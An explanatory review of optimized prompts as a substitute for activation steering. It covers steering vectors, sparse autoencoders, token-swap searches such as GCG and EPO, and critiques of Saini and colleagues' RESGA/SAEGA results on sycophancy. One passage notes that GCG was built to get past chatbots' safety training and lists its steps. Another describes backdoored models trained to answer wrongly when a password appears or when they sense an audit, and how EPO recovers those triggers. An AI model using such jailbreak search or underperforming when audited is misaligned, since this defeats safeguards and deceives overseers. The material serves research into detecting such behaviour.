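# Optimized Prompts as a Substitute for Activation Steering

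## Two ways to change a model's persona: editing activations and writing text

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. Usually, software adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state as the model writes. A suitable vector will increase or reduce how much a chatbot flatters its users. Only someone who controls the running model can do this, so everyone else changes its behaviour by writing instructions to it.

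Since 2025, researchers have tried to get the effect of steering through text alone. They use a model's internals to search for a short string, called an optimized prompt, that affects the model the way a steering vector would, and then give the model that string as an ordinary prompt. Steering and prompting both change a running sum of vectors inside the model, but a prompt can change it only through the text the model reads.

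### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Akar's ETH Zürich thesis, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), divides each layer into two parts. Attention carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

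Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. If h is the vector at one token position, and we ignore a rescaling step, a layer does this:

h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any point it equals the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Here, an activation is the value of the stream at one layer and one token position.

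Steering works because of this additive design. A vector added to the stream remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, whether it was added by an earlier layer or by a researcher intervening at a middle layer.

### Building a steering vector and adding it

The method relies on the assumption, which Akar calls the linear representation hypothesis, that concepts people recognise correspond to directions in the space of activations. If sycophancy has a direction, moving an activation along it should make the answer more sycophantic.

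The standard way to estimate such a direction is a difference of means. A researcher collects examples that show the trait and examples that don't, runs them all through the model, and records the activation at one layer for each. Then:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose a model's residual stream had only two dimensions, and a researcher recorded activations of (3, 4) and (5, 2) for two sycophantic answers and (1, 1) and (1, 3) for two frank ones. The sycophantic mean is (4, 3) and the frank mean is (1, 2), so their difference is v = (3, 1). Most of this vector lies along the first dimension, where the two groups differ. The second dimension, which might reflect the topic of the question, varies a lot within each group, and averaging has cancelled most of that variation. With only the first answer from each group, the vector would have been (3, 4)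 − (1, 1) = (2, 3), which points more towards topic than towards sycophancy.

Early steering research broadly moved from using one pair of prompts to using many. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built vectors from a single pair, such as "Love" minus "Hate". Adding that vector changed a model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, objected that single-pair vectors did not work consistently across behaviours, and averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters, so that they differed in little besides the behaviour.

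To steer, software replaces the activation at the chosen layer with a shifted one:

h ← h + αv

The steering coefficient α sets how far the state moves and in which direction. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. In the toy model, suppose a new question puts the stream at h = (2, 2).

| α | Steered state h + αv |
|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) |
| 0 | (2, 2) |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 2.5) |
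| 1 | (5, 3) |
| 2.5 | (9.5, 4.5) |

Steering can change whether a model agrees with a user. Panickssery and colleagues told Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, that people should eat only dessert at every meal, and asked what it thought. The model called this a great idea when they added twice their sycophancy vector to its activations, and advised against it when they subtracted the same amount.

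The same researchers found that the quality of the text fell as the multiplier grew, both in GPT-4's ratings and to human readers, so they limited its range. The last row of the table may show why. The four recorded activations had first coordinates between 1 and 5, but the steered state's is 9.5, so the later layers have to work from a state unlike any of the examples.

Coefficients from different papers are not comparable, because α multiplies vectors of different lengths. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues scaled theirs to the average size of the residual stream at the layer they edited.

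A direction can be used for measuring as well as steering. The dot product of an activation with v grows with how far the activation extends along v. It is 2×3 + 2×1 = 8 for the toy state (2, 2), and 5×3 + 3×1 = 18 for the state steered with α = 1. Anyone who can read activations can therefore check whether another intervention, such as rewording the prompt, has moved the model in the same direction.

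### Personas, and the instructions people write for them

Lu and colleagues use "persona" to mean a whole character. In their account, a model first learns to predict text by all sorts of speakers, and later training settles it into one role, the helpful "AI Assistant". In most of the work on optimized prompts, a persona is only a recurring tendency that a researcher can turn up or down. Three such tendencies come up repeatedly.

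Sycophancy is agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. Hallucination is making things up, or accepting a false premise and building on it. In one test, Panickssery and colleagues asked the model for the traditional filling of Mexican tacos made from the pages of old books, and with the hallucination vector added, it supplied a recipe. The third tendency, known in the literature as myopic reward, is a preference for a small benefit now over a larger one later. A typical question offers a choice between one cupcake now and two in half an hour.

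Most people who want to change such tendencies do so with a prompt. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) calls prompting the de facto way to control language models, because developers train them so heavily to follow instructions. An instruction meant for the whole conversation belongs in the system prompt, which is text that the operator of a service places before the user's message. To make Llama 2 more sycophantic, Panickssery and colleagues wrote, "You are an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good." To make it less sycophantic, they told it to think for itself and always be truthful.

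Such instructions are easy to read and edit, but they have no equivalent of α. A writer can add "very" or repeat the request, but cannot reliably scale the effect by a chosen factor, such as one and a half.

### Persona vectors as the standard recipe

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and much of the later work on steering character traits follows their method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the steps. A researcher names a trait and describes it briefly. A strong language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it, and the target model answers questions under both. For each answer, the researcher averages the residual stream over all the answer's tokens at a given layer, then takes the difference between the two groups' means. The final vector comes from the layer where steering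 has the strongest effect.

Extracting a persona vector takes little data. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a run with five pairs of system prompts and 400 answers from a small Llama model. The method keeps answers given under the encouraging prompt only if they score above 50 for the trait, and answers given under the discouraging prompt only if they score below 50. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses nearly the same filter, with GPT-4.1-mini scoring answers from 0 to 100, and takes its vector from layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B.

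People often compare the result to a slider. For a model steered towards "evil", the textbook describes slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5, suggestions of manipulation and deception at 1.5, and extreme content delivered with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. It adds that nobody has established how far this progression continues, and that the effect may eventually shrink as α rises.

The comparison fits some traits better than others. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and tried steering coefficients from 0 to 2.5. Steering readily changed sycophancy and hallucination in both models. It hardly changed nine task-completion traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, because both models already showed them strongly without steering. They couldn't compute an "evil" vector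 from gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the evil answers, which left one of the two groups empty and the difference of means undefined. However, a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model worked when they added it to the original.

That refusal shows how much the recipe depends on prompting. System prompts put the model into the two conditions, and the persona vector is the average difference in activations between them. Because text produced that difference, there is some reason to hope that a well-chosen text could produce a similar shift, but only a limited one, since a large α can push the activations further along the vector's direction than any of those prompts did.

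### What each method needs while the model runs

Users with white-box access to a model can read its weights, activations and gradients (a gradient measures how a small change in one quantity would change another). Users with black-box access can only send text in and get text out. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) point out in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that most users have only black-box access.

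Steering requires white-box access for as long as the service runs. Akar notes that the operator must be able to modify the model's hidden states at every generation step, which a chat interface does not allow. Even an operator who has the weights may find steering awkward, because companies usually serve models through an inference engine, software that strips out whatever slows generation down. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v1* that vLLM, a popular open-source engine, does not by itself let anyone read or change a model's internal states. Their plug-in adds a hook, a piece of code that runs inside the model's computation and edits those states. The operator gives the plug-in a configuration file with the steering method, the coefficient, the layers and the location of the vector.

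The hook can be small. The one *VERS* (2026) describes stores only the vector and a schedule for applying it, and doesn't change the weights. But whoever writes the hook has to know the inference engine well. For example, vLLM keeps the residual stream in two separate pieces, so the hook must edit their sum.

Anyone with a text box can use a prompt, and can enter the same words into any engine or commercial interface without new code. Wu likewise argues that, for operators, steering vectors are lightweight but require extra files and integration work that prompts do not.

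### Searching with white-box access, deploying text

Optimized prompts are meant to require white-box access only once, during a search, so that only the resulting text is deployed. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, search for prompts that move the model's activations away from a persona direction. Akar searches for a suffix, a string placed after the user's text, that approximately reproduces the activations a steering vector would produce. Both methods use gradients to guide the choice of tokens, and the running service needs no hook.

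The gain is limited because the search still requires access to a model's weights. Someone who can only chat with a closed model would have to search on a different, open model and hope that the prompt works on the closed one too. The method most clearly benefits people who can download and study a model but have to run it on an engine, or through a hosting company, that accepts only text.

Three more ideas from machine learning come into these searches. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. It computes the strength of feature i as

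aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that the SAE has learned. In the models that Saini and colleagues studied, about 50 features are active at a typical token. People can often put a name to a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a direction built from a handful of features is easier to interpret than a raw difference of means. Saini and colleagues try both kinds.

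Cross-entropy measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token after seeing the tokens before it, then averaging over the text. A token with probability 1/2 contributes about 0.7, and one with probability 1/1,000 contributes about 6.9. A search that ignores cross-entropy tends to return gibberish, so Saini and colleagues penalise high values and call a low value "fluency". A text can be fluent by this measure and still make little sense to a person.

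Each token in a prompt reaches the model's first layer as a vector. In a soft prompt, an optimizer adjusts these vectors freely instead of choosing them from the vocabulary. This makes the search much easier because the optimizer can take small steps in any direction. But the resulting vectors generally match no token, so nobody can type them, and using them requires access to the model's embedding layer. Akar includes soft prompts to estimate how well an input could do if it weren't limited to the vocabulary.

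A prompt that people can send must consist of tokens from the model's vocabulary, which makes good prompts hard to find. Saini and colleagues use eight-token prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible prompts of that length, far too many to try one by one.

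## How a prompt is searched for along a persona direction

Saini and colleagues search this space with two algorithms that differ only in how they get the persona direction. RESGA (residual gradient ascent) takes it directly from the residual stream, while SAEGA (sparse autoencoder gradient ascent) builds it from SAE features. Both score a candidate prompt by how far it turns the model away from the persona, then improve the prompt by replacing one token at a time.

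### The direction to move away from

Both algorithms start from two sets of labelled examples. D⁺ shows the persona the researcher wants to suppress, and D⁻ lacks it. RESGA takes the difference between the means of the two sets, as activation steering does.

Saini and colleagues read the activations at layer 25 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and layer 20 in Gemma 3 4B. They found that early layers did not represent a trait like sycophancy abstractly enough to isolate it. Interventions at the last layers often came too late to overcome the preference the model had already built up for one answer.

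SAEGA runs the same examples through a pretrained SAE and compares each feature's mean strength on the two sets. It keeps the K features with the largest differences, whether positive or negative, and adds up their vectors, weighting each by its difference:

v = Σ wᵢ · (mean strength of feature i on D⁺ − mean strength of feature i on D⁻)

The SAE uses the vector wᵢ to compute the strength of feature i from an activation. Saini and colleagues report results for K = 20.

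Suppose K is 2. A "flattery" feature with w = (1, 0) averages 5 on sycophantic examples and 1 on frank ones, and a "correcting people" feature with w = (0, 1) averages 1 on sycophantic examples and 3 on frank ones. Then v = (5 − 1) × (1, 0) + (1 − 3) × (0, 1) = (4, −2). Moving an activation in the opposite direction to v weakens the flattery feature and strengthens the correcting people feature.

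Unlike a difference of means, the SAE direction leaves out the thousands of features that barely differ between the two sets. But SAEGA still selects features by how well they match the labels. For example, if the sycophantic examples are longer, a feature that responds to length could be among the top 20.

### Scoring a prompt

The score for a prompt t is:

f(t) = −(e(t)·v) / ‖e(t)‖

Here e(t) is the activation at the prompt's last token, read at the same layer, and ‖e(t)‖ is its length. Because of the minus sign, prompts score higher when their activation points away from the persona direction. Dividing by ‖e(t)‖ prevents a prompt whose activation already points away from the persona from scoring higher just because that activation is longer.

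After the division, the score equals −‖v‖ times the cosine of the angle between the activation and v. Its maximum is ‖v‖, reached when the activation points opposite to v. Activation steering has no such limit, because α can always be increased.

The score uses the last token because only that position can reflect the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it.

A prompt might score well on its own but have no effect after a real question. At each step, Saini and colleagues therefore append the candidate prompts to a changing batch of training questions and compute the score after the model has processed both the question and the prompt. This favours prompts that work on many questions.

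### The price of fluency

To keep prompts fluent, Saini and colleagues subtract a penalty from this score, which they take from Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*:

L(t) = f(t) − λ × (mean cross-entropy of t)

The weight λ sets how much steering the search will give up for more probable text. Take a persona direction v = (2, 0) and two candidate prompts:

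| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation e | (3, 4) | (−1, 2) |
| e·v | 6 | −2 |
| Length of e | 5 | 2.24 |
| f | −1.2 | 0.89 |
| Mean cross-entropy | 6 | 9 |
| L at λ = 0.1 | −1.8 | −0.01 |
| L at λ = 1 | −7.2 | −8.1 |

Prompt B turns the model away from the persona and prompt A doesn't, but B is much less probable as text. B therefore scores better only when λ, the weight on the fluency penalty, is below about 0.7.

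Thompson and colleagues used the open model Pythia-12B to measure the cross-entropy of 12-token stretches of the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. The mean was 3.7 and the standard deviation 1.1, so they treat anything below 6 as reasonably normal. By that standard, A is at the edge of ordinary text and B is well outside it. The figures would differ for another model or prompt length.

No single λ suits every persona. Doubling v to (4, 0) keeps its direction but doubles both values of f, so B then stays ahead until λ reaches about 1.4. Thompson and colleagues caution that their settings assume a target on roughly the same scale as the cross-entropy. They solve this by searching with many values of λ at once.

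### Why text cannot simply follow a gradient

The idea of optimizing an input to produce a chosen internal state comes from work on images. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) started from random noise and used derivatives to gradually adjust the image until a particular neuron responded strongly. They could also optimize for combinations of neurons, which are directions in activation space.

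In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to do the same with BERT, Google's language model. A pixel can change from green to red through many intermediate colours, but they point out that there is nothing sensible between the words "green" and "red". A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which text doesn't allow.

One way around this is to optimize a soft prompt and then replace each of its vectors with the nearest real token, but that token may be far from the vector and have a quite different effect.

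Bäuerle and Wexler tried a more gradual version, feeding BERT a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and slowly forcing the mixture to settle on one. It worked for some neurons and failed for others. In one failure, the word that most activated the neuron was "hands", but the search gave it a very low weight early on and couldn't return to it. That left the search choosing among the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. They also found a neuron that responded strongly to "for" but much less to the words with the most similar embeddings. In such a case, the search may have no gradient to follow towards the right word.

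Olah and colleagues report a similar problem with images, where an unconstrained search produces noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the neuron but don't resemble anything in a photograph. Researchers addressed this by adding constraints that favour more natural images, and the fluency penalty similarly favours more natural text.

### Swapping one token at a time

The methods that worked better for text never leave the vocabulary. They begin with a real prompt and replace its tokens one by one.

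Even this needs some guidance. With a vocabulary of 100,000, an eight-token prompt has about 800,000 neighbours that differ from it by a single token, and running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long. But one gradient computation gives a rough estimate for every neighbour. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used such estimates to choose trigger words for classification tasks. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at one position, then:

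estimated gain ≈ g · (embedding of new token − embedding of current token)

Suppose g = (2, −1) and the current token's embedding is (1, 1). Three possible replacements have these estimates:

| New token's embedding | Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 3) | (0, 2) | −2 |
| (3, 0) | (2, −1) | 5 |

The last token looks best by this estimate, but it is also the furthest from the current token, and the estimate assumes that the slope stays constant over that distance. The slope may change, so the search has to test promising tokens on the model.

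Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to get past chatbots' safety training, is built around this test. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, describe the procedure:

1. Start from a prompt and compute the gradient for every vocabulary token at every position.
2. Use the gradients to shortlist the k most promising replacements.
3. Create a batch of candidates by swapping in tokens from the shortlist.
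4. Run the model on each candidate, keep the one with the best actual score, and repeat.

The search uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. The names RESGA and SAEGA are a little misleading, since neither algorithm performs gradient ascent the way a search over images does.

### From one prompt to a population

GCG doesn't limit how strange a prompt can become. Thompson and colleagues developed evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), which adds the fluency penalty and replaces GCG's single prompt with a population of M prompts, one for each of M values of λ. In each iteration, EPO makes several "children" of every prompt, which are copies with one token swapped for a shortlisted alternative. It then pools all the children and picks the best one for each λ. With M = 1 and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG.

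A child can win more than one place. When Thompson and colleagues required a different winner for each λ, the results were substantially worse.

In the worked example, a population with places for λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 would keep both A and B. Over time the population forms a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other candidate beats on both fluency and strength. The researcher can choose a compromise after the search instead of guessing the right λ beforehand.

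Thompson and colleagues showed what a frontier looks like by searching for text that would make Pythia-12B predict the word "grand". Their measure of strength was the model's lead for "grand" over its most likely alternative, in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). These are three of the prompts they found, with their perplexities converted to cross-entropy:

| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Lead for "grand" |
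|---|---|---|
| Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the | 3.8 | −2.25 |
| Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 4.7 | 3.48 |
| Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its | 7.3 | 4.87 |

The second prompt seems to set up the phrase "grand opening". Moving from the first prompt to the second gives a large gain with a small loss of fluency, while moving to the third gives a smaller gain with a much larger loss.

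A population can still get stuck, so Thompson and colleagues restarted EPO every 30 iterations. They drew a value of λ at random, kept the best prompt for that value and discarded the others. This set the search back at first, but within ten iterations the prompts were usually better all along the frontier. A full run of 300 iterations used eight prompts of 12 tokens, with 32 children per prompt and λ from 0.1 to 10. It took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

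They also tested whether EPO could move the residual stream in an arbitrary direction, which is close to what a persona search needs. They picked 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO aligned the activations with the target better than any real text did. When they accepted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better, so much of EPO's advantage came from unnatural prompts. EPO could influence every layer they tried, but it had substantially less effect in the middle ones. A persona direction may be an easier target than a random one, because text that expresses a persona exists.

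### How Saini and colleagues run the search

RESGA and SAEGA use EPO with a larger population and a longer run, evolving 100 prompts of eight tokens for 1,000 iterations. Even with one child per prompt in each iteration, this produces 100,000 candidates. At a restart, Saini and colleagues keep the best prompt under a random λ and reinitialise the rest.

Saini and colleagues start the population in one of two ways. A random start fills all eight positions with tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and tends to produce fragmented or incoherent prompts. A seeded start uses a short phrase loosely related to the persona, such as "Please answer honestly" for sycophancy. In one example, the search turned the seed "I will provide an objective and unbiased evaluation" into "000 I will provide an accurate and detailed". They recommend seeds when people need to understand the prompt, and report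 that seeds reduce steering strength only slightly.

The run ends with a frontier of prompts, whose scores measure activations rather than behaviour. Saini and colleagues therefore append each prompt to held-out questions and measure how much the trait declines in the model's answers. They also check that the decline is consistent across questions, because a prompt could do very well on a narrow group of questions and fail on the rest. Their later analysis focuses on the middle of the frontier, where prompts steer measurably while staying fairly close to normal text.

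### How well the gradient guides the search

The gradient is only a rough predictor of which token swaps will work. Cardoso and colleagues tested it by searching for prompts that activate single SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The swaps that raised the activation came almost evenly from the top and bottom of the gradient-ranked shortlist, although the highest ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Some good tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, were ranked too low. The gradient still seems useful, since Saini and colleagues got worse results when they swapped tokens at random.

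The results also depend on chance and on the starting text. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same prompt, the best and worst results typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation they had recorded on real text. Starting from text written by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of cases, which is consistent with the argument for using seeds. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron from different random starts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. It is probably worth running these methods more than once.

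Some good prompts are hard to reach by changing one token at a time. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a two-token word. Replacing either token alone breaks the word and makes the text less fluent, so the search may never replace both, even when that would help.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar problem in *ContextBench* with models they had trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a two- or three-token password. They attribute this to the lack of reward for a partly correct password.

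Another of their experiments supports choosing an internal target. They trained a model to give wrong answers when the text suggested that someone was auditing it. They first used EPO to raise the probability of wrong answers, but found nothing that resembled the trigger. They then used labelled examples to learn a direction inside the model that indicated an audit, and optimized prompts toward that direction with EPO. The new prompts produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. Saini and colleagues likewise got less reliable results when they optimized for the answers directly. The drawback in both cases is that someone must already have examples of the behaviour.

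The evidence on the fluency penalty is mixed. Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between low cross-entropy and people's ratings of fluency on a sample of texts. But very low cross-entropy often meant that the text repeated a word, so they accepted only outputs with values between 3 and 9. Cardoso and colleagues added the penalty to GCG and found that larger penalty weights (λ) led to weaker activations. Three raters then judged prompts for 60 features, and a penalty with λ = 1 did not significantly change how clearly they could see what each feature responded to. These results are compatible because a prompt can sound natural without making it clear why it works.

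The same difference in goals explains why EPO beats GCG in one comparison and loses in the other. Graham and colleagues counted only outputs in their fluency range, and EPO achieved higher activation than GCG for 92% of features. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency in scoring and let GCG optimize six prompts independently, and GCG did better for 63%.

Graham and colleagues also tried to keep EPO from getting stuck with a variant called EPO-Assist. Every 50 iterations, GPT-4o is given the current prompts and generates new ones, which are added to the gradient-guided search. GPT-4o can change many tokens at once and tends to produce natural text. EPO-Assist achieved higher activations than plain EPO on a majority of the SAE features.

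### Optimizers that let a language model rewrite the prompt

Other optimizers have a language model do all the rewriting. Saini and colleagues compare their methods with one such optimizer, ProTeGi, which Pryzant, Iter and colleagues introduced in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023). ProTeGi requires a starting prompt, some questions with known answers, and black-box access to a model.

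In each round, ProTeGi runs the current prompt on a batch of 64 training examples and collects the mistakes. It gives these to a language model, four at a time, to identify what is wrong with the prompt. Pryzant and colleagues call the resulting criticisms "gradients". In a second request, the model edits the prompt to fix each problem, and in a third, it paraphrases the edited versions.

This produces too many candidates to test each one on all the data. ProTeGi therefore treats the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler deciding which slot machines to play. In one version, it tries every candidate on a few examples, drops the worst, and uses the remaining tests on the others. The best four prompts go on to the next round, and the experiments ran for six rounds. On four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and fake news, the method improved on the starting prompt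 by up to 31%.

ProTeGi differs from RESGA in what it measures as well as in how it edits. It scores the model's answers and doesn't use activations, so it can optimize a prompt directly on a closed commercial model. Because a language model writes every candidate, the result is normally a readable instruction. ProTeGi can also rewrite a whole sentence in one step, where EPO would need a series of one-token changes. But it can explore only the prompts that a language model generates, and it has no persona direction to optimize toward.

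Its "gradients" are gradients only by analogy, and Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found that the analogy doesn't explain why such methods work. They trained optimizers of this family on deliberately wrong answers. If the criticisms worked like gradients, this should have made the prompts worse. But on science questions, logic puzzles and invented arithmetic, accuracy was not significantly lower than after training on correct answers. They attribute this to the optimizers mostly adding general advice, such as how to format an answer or to reason step by step, and seldom learning anything from a particular question. They ran some versions only five times, so they could have missed a moderate effect there.

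RESGA seems to depend much more on its target. When Saini and colleagues replaced the persona direction with a random one, most of the benefit disappeared. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests a difference in what the methods learn. A prompt from ProTeGi might reduce sycophancy because it includes an instruction to think carefully, which would probably help with many other things too.

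## What optimized prompts achieve on persona tests

Saini and colleagues tested RESGA and SAEGA on sycophancy, hallucination and myopic reward in three small open chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. On average, the optimized prompts did better than a hand-written instruction or a steering vector. But many scores are close to chance, and the models never had to write a full answer.

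### Scores on two-choice questions

Each question offers a desirable and an undesirable answer. In the sycophancy questions, a user states an opinion and the model chooses between agreeing and disagreeing. These questions come from datasets by Perez and colleagues, which cover philosophy, politics and natural language processing, according to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). The hallucination questions come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

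Saini and colleagues compute the probability that the model gives to each answer, given the question and the prompt, and count the more probable one as its choice. The error rate is the share of questions on which the undesirable answer is more probable. If a model gives the sycophantic answer a probability of 0.30 and the other answer 0.28, that counts as an error. A prompt that changes the figures to 0.28 and 0.30 removes the error, although each probability has moved by only 0.02.

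These are the average error rates over the nine combinations of persona and model:

| Method | Average error (%) |
|---|---|
| RESGA | 45.8 |
| SAEGA | 46.4 |
| ProTeGi | 47.4 |
| GCG, optimizing the answer directly | 53.6 |
| Manual prompt, such as "Answer honestly" | 55.5 |
| Steering vector | 56.1 |

RESGA and SAEGA clearly beat the manual prompt and the steering vector, but ProTeGi comes within two points of them without access to the model's internals. The percentages suggest the hallucination test had 164 questions and the myopic reward test had 200. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the experiments don't establish that searching along a persona direction works better than asking a language model to rewrite the prompt.

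The average also combines tests with different targets. The ideal error rate is zero for hallucination and myopic reward, but Saini and colleagues aim for 50% on sycophancy, because a model should not systematically agree or disagree with the user. A prompt that made the model contradict every user would improve the average even though it missed the 50% target.

### Where the gains are, and what they depend on

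The individual results vary a lot. The last three columns below come from ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method. One optimizes the answers instead of the activations, another swaps tokens at random instead of using gradients, and the third replaces the persona direction with a random direction.

| Error (%) | RESGA | SAEGA | Optimize answers | Random swaps | Random direction |
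|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama | 49.9 | 49.8 | 55.8 | 68.0 | 74.1 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen | 50.6 | 50.0 | 73.5 | 71.7 | 84.6 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma | 62.7 | 70.7 | 58.7 | 76.0 | 81.5 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 45.1 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 50.4 | 68.3 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 41.5 | 40.9 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 54.3 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | 51.2 | 49.1 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 84.7 |
| Myopic reward, Llama | 38.5 | 31.5 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 50.5 |
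| Myopic reward, Qwen | 38.5 | 40.5 | 48.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 |
| Myopic reward, Gemma | 34.5 | 38.5 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 61.0 |

Saini and colleagues' headline claim is that sycophancy fell from 79.24% to 49.90%. The 49.90% is SAEGA's average over Llama and Qwen. It excludes Gemma, where SAEGA reduced sycophancy only from 82.00% to 70.70%. With Gemma included, sycophancy fell from about 80% to 57%. On Gemma, optimizing the answers worked better than either of the new methods.

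The hallucination results are weak. RESGA and SAEGA score between 41% and 51%, when guessing between two answers would give 50%. On Qwen, the two baselines, a manual prompt and a steering vector, both had lower error rates. That comparison is uncertain, because the baselines' percentages seem to fit a test of 138 questions instead of 164. If so, the methods weren't all tested on the same questions.

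The myopic reward results are the best evidence that the prompts do more than make the model guess. SAEGA's 31.5% on Llama is about five standard errors below 50%, and RESGA scores below 40% on all three models. A model could still get such scores by favoring one answer letter, if that letter went with the patient answer more often than not.

The ablations suggest that the target direction matters more than the gradient. The average error is 57.7% with random swaps and 67.5% with a random direction. This makes sense because the search with random swaps still tests its candidates against the persona direction and keeps the best ones, while the search with a random direction selects prompts for something unrelated to the persona.

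The column for optimizing the answers is identical to the GCG baseline in all nine cases, so both are probably the same experiment. The column therefore doesn't provide separate support for choosing an internal target.

### Side effects inside the models

Saini and colleagues also used an SAE to check whether steering put the models into unusual internal states. Adding the steering vector raised the number of active features per token from about 50 to more than 150. SAEGA kept it between 50 and 60, and RESGA's count fell between those of SAEGA and the vector.

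They take this as evidence that SAEGA respects the model's natural structure. But the comparison with the steering vector depends on the vector's strength, since a smaller coefficient would probably have activated fewer extra features. The number of active features can also be normal even when they are the wrong features for the question.

Their other check was perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so lower values mean the model predicts the text better. With the discovered prompts in front of the text, perplexity fell from 12.56 to 12.07 on Llama and from 30.51 to 29.19 on Gemma, but rose from 10.88 to 12.48 on Qwen. Saini and colleagues call the changes negligible, which seems to understate Qwen's 15% increase. The check shows that the prompts don't badly damage the models' ability to predict ordinary prose, but it doesn't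 test whether the models can still answer questions well.

### What a sycophancy score of 50% can mean

Saini and colleagues describe a sycophancy score of 50% as perfect neutralization. A model with fixed views would score about 50% if half the users shared them, but so would a model that ignored the question.

The letters attached to the answers create another possibility. Imagine 100 questions on which a model always agrees with the user. The sycophantic answer is (A) on 70 of them and (B) on the other 30. These changes would have the following effects:

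| Change in the model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| It ignores the user's opinion and holds fixed views | about 50% |
| It picks answers at random | about 50% |
| It switches from (A) to (B) on 50 questions | 50% |
| It always answers (B) | 30% |

The fourth row is close to a finding by Saini and colleagues. In their sycophancy data, the sycophantic answer often had the label (A), and some optimized prompts contained the letter "B", including one that ended in "apol al b". Language models tend to repeat tokens that have already appeared, so a "B" in the prompt makes "B" a more likely answer. Saini and colleagues call this token priming. It lowers the measured sycophancy without changing how the model treats the user's opinion.

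Saini and colleagues associate token priming mainly with RESGA and argue that SAEGA's prompts more often work through meaning. On the sycophancy questions, SAEGA made "Yes", "True" and "Agree" less likely as next words and "However" and "But" more likely. On the myopic reward questions, both methods raised the probability of words such as "Future", "Long" and "Wait". Such changes are desirable, although the error rate is based only on the probabilities of the listed answers.

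SAEGA has this problem too. Its best result was on myopic reward in Llama, and the example prompt for that case, "Radi Answerologists: B You prefer" (with a line break before the last word), contains a standalone letter "B". The paper doesn't report the score with the letter removed, which would have been an easy way to find out how much it mattered.

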